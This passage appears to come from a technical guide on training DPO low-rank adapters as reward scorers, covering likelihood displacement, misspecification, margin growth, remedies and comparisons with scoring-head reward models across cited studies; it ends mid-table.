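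| Batch size and length | 16 pairs, one epoch (1,250 steps) |
| Validation | Every 125 steps |

Before the run, the developer checks that the loss on a few batches is 0.693 and reads some formatted examples in full. After trying the three learning rates, the developer picks the one with the highest validation accuracy, or the lowest validation loss if the accuracies are within a point of each other. The developer then trains twice more at that rate with different random seeds to see how much of any difference is due to chance. Lin and colleagues needed about 36 hours on one A100 GPU to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch on about 100,000 examples, so a DPO run on a fifth of that data should take well under a day.

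The developer then runs the test set once and records four accuracies: on all pairs, on pairs with the same safety label, on pairs with a shorter chosen answer, and against the helpfulness labels. Beside them, the developer records the length rule's accuracy on the same pairs.

The saved adapter has about 40 million parameters and takes up 80 MB in a 16-bit format. Its folder should also contain β, the base model's version, the prompt template, the length limit, the list of test questions, the test results and the scores of 20 fixed responses. Anyone who loads the adapter later can rescore those responses before using it. A difference larger than rounding error means the base model, template or β is wrong.

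## How DPO training can distort the scores

A model trained with DPO can rank almost every validation pair correctly and still produce misleading scores. The loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so it doesn't directly constrain how improbable both become, what happens to responses outside the dataset, or how large the margin grows. A model that isn't flexible enough may also learn the wrong order even when every label is correct.

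### When both responses become less likely

Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected one by 25. The scores are −1.0 and −2.5, so the margin is 1.5. The scorer ranks the pair correctly and predicts an 82% preference for the chosen response. But training has made the chosen response about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely and the rejected one about 72 billion (e²⁵) times less likely.

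Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this fall in the probability of chosen responses "likelihood displacement". The fall can persist throughout training. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the three later epochs.

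When DPO training lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the probability they lose moves to other responses. By the normalisation identity, the average of exp(score/β) over the reference model's responses is always 1. So if both responses in a pair score below zero, some other response must score above zero, and therefore above the chosen response.

How much the other responses' scores rise depends on how much probability moves. One long response has almost no probability to lose, but training usually changes whole groups of similar responses together. Suppose responses like the chosen one make up 40% of the reference model's probability, and responses like the rejected one make up another 40%. If both groups fall as in the example, the remaining 20% must take up nearly all the probability. If those responses rise equally, each becomes about five times as likely and scores 0.1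 × log 5 = +0.16. The scorer then gives any of them a 76% chance of being preferred to the chosen response, although no labeller compared the two.

### When displacement harms a scorer

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Even catastrophic displacement harms a scorer only if the scorer has to score the responses that gained probability. If the probability has moved to gibberish, the model is useless as a generator, but it may still rank sensible responses correctly. A scorer that filters a dataset much like its training pairs is also fairly safe, because the probabilities of good and bad responses fall together and stay in the same order. Best-of-N sampling is riskier, since the candidates may include kinds of response that the training pairs lacked.

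The training in one *Unintentional Unalignment* experiment would have harmed both uses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from refusals to harmful answers, so some harmful answers must have positive scores relative to the original model, and some refusals must have negative ones. The researchers tested only what the model wrote, not how it ranked responses, but this shift is reason not to trust such a model as a harmlessness scorer.

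A developer can check for this problem by sampling several responses from the base model for each validation prompt and scoring both the samples and the chosen response. If the samples often score higher, the developer should read them to see whether they are better.

### Why the chosen response falls

Researchers had previously attributed the fall in the chosen answer's probability to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or output tokens, and the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that the probability can fall without any of these. They trained models on one prompt at a time, using prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement and answers that were one token long. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability, averaged over ten runs.

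| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen answer | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The change in the last row is harmless because the answer means the same with or without a capital letter. In the other rows, training on two answers with similar meanings raised the probability of answers with the opposite meaning. The results were similar without supervised fine-tuning.

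The distortion comes from how a model computes next-token probabilities. The model has a vector for each token, and the better that vector matches the model's internal state, the more probable the token is. Training the model to favour one token over another moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors differ only in how affirmative a token is, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Favouring "No" over "Never" then moves the state in the affirmative direction, because −1 minus −2 is +1. A step of size 1 changes the match by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". "No" becomes more probable relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more probable relative to both.

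For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With H₊ and H₋ as the sums of the internal states over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses,

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_+,H_-\rangle-\lVert H_+\rVert^2$$

A higher value means the model represents the two responses more similarly, in which case the theory predicts more displacement. The measure correctly identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement in two datasets. Removing the pairs with high values also prevented the drop in refusals better than adding a supervised term to the loss did. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that other studies agree similar responses are a cause of displacement, though they measure similarity in different ways.

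Edited pairs, such as two answers that differ only in a date, isolate factual accuracy well, but their similarity probably makes them prone to displacement. A scorer trained only on such pairs might score a vague answer with no date higher than the correct one. Discarding the pairs would lose the cleanest examples of the objective, so it seems better to keep them and add pairs in which a correct, specific answer is preferred to a vague one.

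Pipano and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different problem, in which the penalty for leaving the reference model covers only responses in the dataset. If t is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, the response contributes its old probability times t log t to the KL penalty. This contribution is negative when t is between 0 and 1, and lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Normally, lowering the probability of some responses raises that of others, which adds more to the penalty than the lowering removes. If unseen responses carry no penalty, probability can move to them without adding anything. The best solution then cuts every response in the dataset to 37% of its old probability or less, provided that some unseen response has at least as high a reward. The result shows that the loss permits displacement, but not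 that training must produce it.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) tracked where probability moved during DPO training in a model with 410 million parameters. Probability moved towards outputs the model was already confident in, and responses that were already improbable became disproportionately less likely. If larger models behave the same way, an adapter will tend to give high scores to whatever the base model was likely to write. Good but unusual responses, including those from other models, would score too low.

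### How a limited model can reverse a preference

Gopalan and colleagues call DPO misspecified because a limited model can learn only the closest reward it can express. With unlimited data, that is the reward that minimises

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n\;d_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*\,\Vert\,p\big)$$

Here n is the number of times each comparison appears in the data, p\* is the true probability that the first response wins, p is the probability that the model predicts, and d_KL is the KL divergence between these probabilities. DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards the model can express. Each comparison is weighted by its count, so the result fits common comparisons more closely at the expense of rare ones.

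The paper's example has one prompt and three responses. Their true rewards are equivalent to 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, so the correct order is B, A, C. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. Leaving out a shared constant, the scores are βθ for A, −βθ for B and 0 for C. Raising A's score always lowers B's by the same amount, and C always stays in the middle, so the model cannot produce the correct order.

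Suppose nearly all the data compare A with C. A wins 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. The model can achieve this only with βθ = 1, which gives B a score of −1. B is the best response but ranks last, even though every label followed the true rewards. With β = 1, the average true reward of the model's output falls from 1 to 0.85.

| Comparisons in the data | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Resulting order |
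|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all A with C | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | A, C, B |
| Almost all A with B | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 | B, C, A |
| All three equally common | −0.43 | +0.43 | 0 | B, C, A |

Gopalan and colleagues describe the result for A–B comparisons as the desired one because the best response comes first. That is good enough for a generator or for best-of-N sampling, but the model still ranks C above A, which matters when it is used as a scorer. If the other two comparisons are equally common, the best response drops to last place once A–C pairs exceed about 65% of the data.

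This reversal is worse than likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response loses probability but usually keeps its lead over the rejected one. Here B loses probability while A, the worse response, gains it.

### What this may mean for low-rank adapters

Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their models, so we can only infer how their result applies to LoRA. An adapter is more limited than the full model, so it should be more sensitive to the mix of pairs. But the one-parameter example greatly exaggerates the problem. A rank-8 adapter has millions of parameters and can probably fit every margin in a dataset of 20,000 pairs. Errors are more likely on new responses, where the training pairs don't determine the scores.

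The random initial values of the adapter's matrix A may also affect the scores. The first training step changes only B, so A limits how that step can change the scores. Different seeds therefore make different rewards easier to learn at first. This difference may fade because both matrices change later, but it is another reason to train with several seeds and compare the rankings.

If most pairs in a dataset contrast a mediocre response with a terrible one, the scorer may fit that contrast at the expense of the one between good and mediocre responses. A developer who wants to pick the best of several good drafts should therefore include many pairs in which both responses are good. To test whether the adapter has too little capacity, the developer can train it on two different mixes of pairs, each at a low and a high rank. If changing the mix alters the ranking of good responses at low rank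 but not at high rank, limited capacity is the likely cause.

### Margins without a limit

When every label for a pair favours the same response, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. It is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at 10, and it never reaches zero. Most datasets contain each pair only once, with one label, so a flexible model can separate all the training pairs and keep widening every margin. β does not prevent this, because the loss does not penalise large differences between the two log-ratios, even the difference of 100 needed for a margin of 10 at β = 0.1. The final margin then depends heavily on how long training lasted, and much less on how strongly people prefer one response.

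*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports a DPO run in which at least 96% of the margin came from rejected responses becoming less likely. The data were 647 synthetic pairs about company filings. In most pairs, the rejected answer was a shortened copy of a good one with the numbers and dates removed, and in the rest it named the wrong software tool. The run trained a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3.5-4B with length-normalised DPO (β = 0.5) and a supervised term to support the chosen responses. After 180 steps, the average margin was 7.12 on the training pairs and 6.98 on held-out ones. Since the two are so close, memorisation does not explain the large margins. The pairs were easy to tell apart.

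A margin of 7 means a predicted probability of 99.9% that one answer is preferred to the other. That may be reasonable when the other answer has had its facts removed, but the same scorer could give an equally large margin on a harder pair and be wrong. Large margins also make scores harder to combine, because the objective with the easiest training pairs can outweigh the others.

Yuan found that the margin also depends on numerical precision. The adapters were trained on a base model compressed to 4-bit numbers. When Yuan attached them to the uncompressed 16-bit model, the average margin on the training pairs fell from 7.12 to 2.95. The margin on shortened answers fell from 8.12 to 2.47, while the margin on wrong tools fell only from 4.92 to 4.02, so wrong tools then had the larger margin. A developer should therefore score with the same precision as in training, and record that precision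 with the adapter.

Two changes to the loss give the margin a finite target. Conservative DPO treats a fixed share of the labels as wrong. With a share of 10%, the best margin is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here Δ is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the target for Δ is 5, so the target margin, βΔ, is 0.5. If a share p of labels favours one response, the margin in its favour that minimises the loss is p − 0.5. The scores therefore have to be interpreted according to the loss used. An IPO margin of 0.25 means a 75% preference, whereas the logistic function would give 56%.

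### Which remedies preserve the ranking

Researchers usually judge remedies for displacement by what the model writes afterwards. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, also measured ranking accuracy. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested them on held-out pairs from it and on pairs from HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2. They compared plain DPO with several alternatives:

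- DPO+SFT adds a supervised term that raises the probability of the chosen response.
- DPOP adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model.
- SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the score.
- N-DPO, their own method, divides log-probabilities by length and adds a penalty for changes in the combined per-token probability of the two responses. N-SimPO adds the same penalty to SimPO.

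The table gives the average accuracy over the three datasets.

| Method | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 7B SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.3% | 67.5% | 62.8% |
| DPO+SFT | 54.4% | 38.9% | 59.1% |
| DPOP | 61.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
| SimPO | 67.9% | 66.8% | 56.4% |
| N-SimPO | 67.4% | 67.1% | 59.2% |
| N-DPO | See below | 70.3% | 64.1% |

Im and colleagues conclude that DPO+SFT and DPOP lose more accuracy than the other methods. DPO+SFT did worse than plain DPO in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and DPOP did worse in seven. A plausible reason is that supporting the chosen response also raises the scores of responses that resemble the chosen ones, even in features that the rejected ones share.

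The size of the loss is less certain, because the researchers picked each method's settings by writing quality rather than ranking accuracy. They also divided all scores by length, which ordinary DPO does not do in training. The 38.9% for DPO+SFT on Llama is below chance and probably reflects a failed run, since the model's win rate on a writing benchmark also fell from 25.1% to 4.1%.

The published figures for N-DPO on Mistral appear to contain an error. The UltraFeedback accuracy, 94.28%, is identical to the model's score on a writing benchmark, and the next two values seem to have shifted one column to the right. On the other two models, N-DPO beat DPO in five of six comparisons, by 2.0 points on average, which is a promising but modest gain from one study.

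Gopalan and colleagues seem to contradict the result for DPOP, since they found that it improved accuracy more than DPO in 8 of 12 comparisons. The two studies probably measured different things. Gopalan and colleagues report improvements over the base model, but the base model can't rank responses by implicit reward because all its scores are zero. They must have compared the probabilities of the responses directly, without subtracting the reference model's. DPOP has an advantage on that measure because it discourages the probability of chosen responses from falling.

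The same caution applies to the paper's remedy, AuxDPO, which beat DPO in all 12 comparisons. AuxDPO adds an adjustable number to the score of each training response to account for the part of the true reward that the model cannot represent. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes that would not affect the best RLHF policy. New responses don't have these numbers, so the scorer still relies on the implicit reward alone, and its ranking accuracy needs a separate test.

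SquaredPO, which Pipano and colleagues propose, reduces displacement but complicates scoring. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, only 4.21% kept falling, and the model's win rate against the original stayed near 51% for four epochs, while DPO's dropped to 34.7%. However, the loss replaces log t in the score with (log t)/t, which peaks at t = e and then declines, where t is again the ratio of new to old probability. A response that has become 20 times as likely therefore scores 0.15β, while one that has become only twice as likely scores 0.35β, the reverse of their order under the usual log-ratio.

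Some remedies act only on the rejected response. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lower its probability less strongly once the margin reaches a target that grows with length. They reason that pushing it down further also lowers the probability of the words it shares with the chosen response. They tested this on models that answer questions about images, so their results do not show how the change affects ranking.

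### Does any variant beat plain DPO?

Yuan cites a finding from Li (2026), *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, that none of 20 DPO variants outperforms plain DPO. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with each method on school mathematics problems, using five random seeds. The 20 methods include plain DPO itself, so Li made 19 comparisons and divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19, giving 0.0026, to guard against chance findings.

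| Method | Correct answers | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | +4.12 points | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | +3.85 points | 0.019 |
| DPO | 49.76% | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.23% | −11.54 points | below 0.0001 |

DPOP and ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training in one loss, both did better than DPO, but neither passed the strict threshold. Li states that the experiment could reliably detect differences of one point, but this cannot be right because plain DPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.27 points between seeds. A rough calculation suggests that only a gain of about seven points would have passed reliably. The experiment therefore leaves open whether either method improves on DPO.

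The ranking also changed with model size. At 7 billion parameters, with LoRA, SimPO scored 85.82% and DPO 83.85%. Li tested the answers that models wrote, so the finding is weak evidence about scorers. DPOP, which was among the best methods in Li's tests, was among the worst in the ranking tests by Im and colleagues. Plain DPO is still the sensible starting point for a scorer, with N-DPO as an alternative to try on the developer's own validation pairs.

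## Testing the scorer against reward models with a scoring head

A developer can train a scorer on preference pairs either with DPO or by adding a scoring head to the base model. Both methods can use the same base model and the same pairs. The resulting scorers differ only in how they compute the score, but this can have a large effect on how well they rank responses that were not in the training data.

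### Setting up a fair comparison

The natural comparison for the harmlessness adapter specified earlier is a second rank-16 adapter on the same layers of the same base model, with a scoring head on top. The base model's internal states have 4,096 dimensions, so the head adds only about 4,096 parameters to the adapter's 40 million. Both scorers should train on the same pairs, but each needs its own hyperparameter search. Lin and colleagues tuned the two separately and chose a learning rate five times higher for the scoring head than for DPO, and one epoch instead of two.

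Both scorers then rank the same test pairs, and the comparison depends only on the pairs where exactly one scorer is right. Suppose that on 3,000 pairs the DPO adapter alone is right on 250 and the scoring head alone on 330. The head leads by 80 pairs, or 2.7 percentage points. The standard error of that lead is about √(250 + 330) = 24 pairs, or 0.8 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate samples would give a larger standard error, 1.1 points, because it ignores that both scorers ranked the same pairs.

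Held-out pairs from the training dataset show whether a scorer has learned the labels, but in use it will have to score responses from other models, in other styles and on other subjects. A change of wording is the easiest of these to test. The developer asks a language model to rewrite both responses in each pair with the same meaning but different words, keeps the original label, and measures the accuracy again. The developer also needs to check the rewrites, because they can soften a harmful answer or correct a wrong one. This test doesn't make sense for an objective such as politeness, where the labels depend partly on the choice of words.

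In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) test ten kinds of change. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and five alter the responses, for example by using synonyms, translating them or adding Markdown. They compare the predicted preference, σ(margin), before and after each change. This can reveal damage that accuracy misses, such as a fall from 95% to 55%, which leaves the ranking correct. To judge whether an average fall could be chance, they randomly flip the signs of the differences many times and count how often the average fall is at least as large as the one observed. They also correct for running many tests, because one test in twenty would otherwise raise a false alarm at the usual threshold.

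A scorer whose predictions are all close to 50% can show only a small fall in confidence, so it can look robust while being useless. The developer should therefore report accuracy alongside the size of the fall. The measure seems to matter in practice. When Zang and colleagues trained policies with ten reward models, the models with larger falls produced policies that degraded more under the same kinds of change, with a rank correlation of −0.88.

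To test the scorer on new domains, the developer needs pairs labelled for the same objective on other kinds of prompt. For example, a harmlessness scorer trained on the provocative questions in BeaverTails should also be tested on ordinary requests, where the less harmful answer may be harder to identify.

If the scorer will be used for best-of-N sampling, the test should use it too. The developer samples several candidates per prompt from the policy that will generate them in practice, has people or a trusted check identify the best one, and counts how often the scorer gives it the highest score. With four candidates, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. This test is harder than ranking pairs because the scorer has to score the best candidate above all the others.

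### Familiar and shifted data

Lin and colleagues published the first systematic comparison in 2024. They trained both kinds of scorer on three datasets: UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena (conversations in which users compared two models). They tested each scorer on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. The table averages their results over the three base models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B.

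| Training data | Own dataset: DPO | Own dataset: head | Other datasets: DPO | Other datasets: head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

The scoring head and DPO's implicit reward performed about equally on familiar data, where the scoring head was ahead in 52% of comparisons, but the scoring head was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons on shifted data. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward dropped by 3% on average and 7% at worst. Some models did better with DPO than with a scoring head on their own dataset but worse on the others, so a developer who tested only on held-out pairs from that dataset would have picked the weaker scorer.

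Changing the dataset changes the prompts, the responses and the labellers all at once. To separate the effects of the first two, Lin and colleagues ran two further tests with Gemma 2B. In one, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 then compared. The scoring head did better than DPO in both. There were exceptions in other tests. For example, when Gemma 2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, it ranked UltraFeedback pairs about a point better with DPO.

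They also measured how much the gap lowers performance in iterative DPO, where a scorer labels new training data. The policy, again Gemma 2B, wrote eight responses to each new prompt. The scorer marked the response it rated highest as chosen and the one it rated lowest as rejected, and the policy trained on these pairs before the next round. They measured performance as the share of the policy's answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's, adjusted for length.

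| Scorer | Before training | After ordinary DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring head | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Labels from the scoring head added 3.8 points to ordinary DPO, and labels from the implicit reward added 1.0. Scoring is difficult in this procedure because the prompts are new and the responses change every round. The result comes from one small model, but a few points of ranking accuracy evidently made a large difference to the labels.

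On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, whether a scoring head or DPO did better depended on the training data. Gemma 2B averaged 69.4% with a scoring head and 63.8% with DPO after training on UltraFeedback, and 68.5% and 61.6% respectively after training on HH-RLHF. After training on Chatbot Arena, DPO scored higher, at 60.1% against 56.3%. In safety, the category most relevant to a harmlessness scorer, the scoring head did better with all three datasets, by 5.8 points with HH-RLHF.

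These figures are not comparable with scores on RewardBench 2. The newer benchmark, with its four-way items, is the better guide for best-of-N sampling. But its top-ranked models differ in base model, size and training data, so the ranking cannot show how much the form of the score contributed. To measure that, a developer can run the benchmark on two scorers that match in those three respects and differ only in the form of the score.

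### Does a DPO scorer have to learn to write?

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the gap is not explained by the fact that DPO trains the model to produce good responses as well as recognise them. That explanation is appealing because a scoring head only has to recognise a good response, which is often easier than producing one.

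Their argument uses a simple construction. Take the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Every correct response then scores exactly δ more than every incorrect one, so the scorer is perfect. The rescaling can only reduce the probabilities, which gives

$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\le\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)\,e^{\delta/\beta}$$

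With β = 0.1 and a margin of δ = 1, the factor is at most about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the perfect scorer produces one at most once in 45 million.

To test this, they used Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes along a graph's edges that visit every vertex once. A proposed cycle is easy to check, but there is no known efficient general method for finding one. Each prompt described a graph with ten vertices. The chosen response was a valid cycle, and the rejected response was an invalid route. They trained Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on 1,000 such pairs.

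On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward picked the valid cycle 99.3% of the time and the scoring head 98.0%. Yet the DPO model wrote no valid cycles when sampled once for each training and test graph. One sample per graph cannot rule out occasional success, but the model is clearly far better at recognising valid cycles than at writing them. The experiment also shows that an implicit reward can match a scoring head when the test responses have the same form and vocabulary as the training ones.

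### What each score learns from a pair

Razin and colleagues trace the gap to how a single training step affects other responses. In their mathematical analysis, they hold the model's internal states fixed and train only the last layer, which is the scoring head in one type of model and the vectors that represent the output tokens in the other.

Write h for the internal state after the whole prompt and response. For a scoring head, a step on one preference pair changes the score of a new response in proportion to

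$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\,h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\rangle$$

The new response's score rises if its internal state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Internal states tend to reflect meaning, so the score can rise even if the new response shares no words with the chosen one.

The implicit reward also depends on which tokens the response contains. Suppose a model answers a question with one token and gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.3, "no" 0.1 and "never" 0.1. A developer trains it to prefer "yes" to "no". The step moves the vector for "yes" towards the internal state and the vector for "no" away from it, and leaves the other two vectors alone. Since the probabilities must still add up to 1, all four scores also shift by a shared amount. In arbitrary units:

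| Token | Direct change | Shared shift | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | +1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| no | −1 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| sure | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| never | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The scores of "sure" and "never" fall by exactly the same amount, although "sure" means the same as the chosen answer, so the training has not helped the scorer tell which of the two is better. Razin and colleagues prove that, however long training lasts, the implicit reward is right on exactly 50% of pairs of unseen tokens if the training responses are single tokens and the internal states are fixed. A scoring head can still rank such pairs correctly if the internal states separate good answers from bad ones.

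For longer responses, every position in the new response interacts with every position in the two training responses. The similarity of the internal states at the two positions sets the size of each interaction, together with a coefficient

$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-p(a)-q(b)+\sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

Here a is the token in the new response and b is the token in the training response. The model's next-token probabilities are p at b's position and q at a's position. The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is positive for matching tokens. It tends to be negative when the tokens differ but each would fit in the other's place, as synonyms do. If the new response has "sure" where the chosen response has "yes", the coefficient is −0.3 − 0.5 + 0.36 = −0.44. Raising the score of a chosen response can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase.

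A realistic dataset contains most of the common tokens many times, so the failure should be partial. Full training also changes the internal states, which the theory doesn't account for, so experiments are needed to measure how much of the effect remains.

### Rewording in a controlled test

The first experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four chosen responses expressing agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones expressing disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". They trained all the weights of four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds of scorer ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts. When they replaced the responses with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the scoring head was still right every time, but the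 implicit reward was right about 2% of the time.

An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit reward must have learned something that reliably favoured the wrong answer. The cause may be the word "My", which begins both paraphrases of agreement and two of the four rejected training responses, but none of the chosen ones. DPO would have lowered the score of "My" as an opening word. This is still reliance on a superficial cue, and the scoring head ignored the same cue. But with only two paraphrases on each side, one word could produce most of the effect, and other paraphrases might have given an accuracy closer to 50%.

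### Rewording and new domains on real data

In the larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six instruction-following models, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They had GPT-4.1 reword the test responses with as little overlap with the originals as possible and translate them into French and Spanish. They read 40 of the rewordings and found one that had changed the meaning, and a second model flagged 9 of 400. To test new domains, they used mathematics and code from RewardBench and a second mathematics dataset, RewardMATH. Each accuracy below is an average over the six models and three random seeds.

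| Test pairs | Scoring head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Reworded | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| In French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| In Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| *Average, reworded or translated* | *66.5%* | *60.2%* |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| *Average, new domains* | *62.1%* | *72.0%* |

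Reward models with a scoring head clearly outperform the implicit reward on familiar data and on changed wording, but score ten points lower on new domains. Razin and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward relies more on token-level cues. They count even the held-out pairs as a mild change of wording, because those pairs are similar in content to the training data but use different words.

The table supports this conclusion less directly than the averages suggest. Rewording lowered the accuracy of both scorers by almost the same amount, 6.5 points for the head and 6.7 for the implicit reward, and the head was already 10.6 points more accurate on the original text. Rewording does hurt the implicit reward more relative to guessing, since it loses nearly half its lead over 50% while the head loses about a quarter. Translation hurts the head more, lowering its accuracy by 9 to 11 points,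 compared with only about 3 for the implicit reward.

Zang and colleagues' audit of 26 existing models also shows that scoring heads are sensitive to wording. On conversational pairs, 17 of the 21 models with scoring heads became significantly less confident when synonyms replaced key words, and 18 did so after translation. Tulu 2 13B, a DPO model, showed no significant fall in confidence for any of the ten changes, but SOLAR 10.7B Instruct, also trained with DPO, showed significant falls for all five changes to the responses. Two models are too few to show how DPO-trained scorers behave in general, and the audit does not compare them with scoring heads trained on the same data.

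Repeating the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH gave stronger evidence for Razin and colleagues' explanation. Both scorers reached 97% on held-out pairs. On the mathematics pairs from RewardBench, which cover the same subject in a different form, the scoring head reached 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%, barely better than guessing. The implicit reward had scored 73.7% on the same pairs after training on general conversation, so it seems to have learned a pattern in the RewardMATH answers that did not carry over to RewardBench. The scoring head's result is suspiciously high for such small models, and may mean that the two datasets share some feature besides correctness that makes the chosen answers easy to spot. On general conversation, both maths-trained scorers did slightly worse than guessing.

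Razin and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the pattern, and the results supported neither. Averaging the internal states over the whole response, instead of reading only the last one, made little difference to how the scoring head behaved. Removing the reference model made little difference to how the implicit reward behaved. The pattern also remained when they changed the learning rate and β. They ran these checks on only one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

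### Why the two studies disagree on familiar data

Lin and colleagues found that the two scorers performed about equally on familiar data, while Razin and colleagues found that the scoring head led by 10.6 points. The choice of dataset explains part of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues averaged over three datasets, and on UltraFeedback alone their scoring head led by 2.7 points on Gemma 2B and 2.6 on Gemma 7B, while the two scorers tied on Mistral 7B. That still leaves a lead of about 2 points in one study and 10.6 in the other on the same kind of data.

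The amount of training is the most likely reason for the rest. Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 examples for one or two epochs. Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs for five epochs, with the same learning rate for both, until the scorers ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly. By then, a scorer that relies on particular tokens may well have memorised them. Training on 50 times as many examples exposes it to far more ways of saying the same thing, so fewer words in the test set are new to it. This explanation fits Razin and colleagues' theory, but nobody has tested it by varying only the number of pairs.

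Chance is a less likely explanation for the scoring head's advantage on UltraFeedback. The test had only 200 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, but the scoring head was more accurate with every model and every seed.

The studies also disagree about new domains. On RewardBench's reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code, Lin and colleagues' Gemma 2B, trained on UltraFeedback, scored 83.0% with a head and 71.7% with DPO. Razin and colleagues found DPO well ahead on samples of the same material. DPO's advantage in new domains may therefore be limited to small training sets, where the head has seen too few pairs to find a direction that generalises. A developer with 20,000 pairs, a number between the two studies' training set sizes, can't safely count on that advantage, and it is also unclear which study's results on familiar data would apply.

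### A test of changing preferences

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether scorers can follow what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, such as a terse legal definition and a chatty explanation for teenagers. Other prompts described situations in which one of the four was the right choice. A scorer therefore cannot succeed by always favouring one style. Each prompt came in three wordings, which tests how scorers handle rewording of the request but not of the response.

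Two of the 24 scorers come from the Tulu 3 8B family, one with a scoring head and one trained with DPO. The table also shows the best scoring head and several language models that Zhou and Li prompted to act as judges.

| Scorer | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four found |
|---|---|---|
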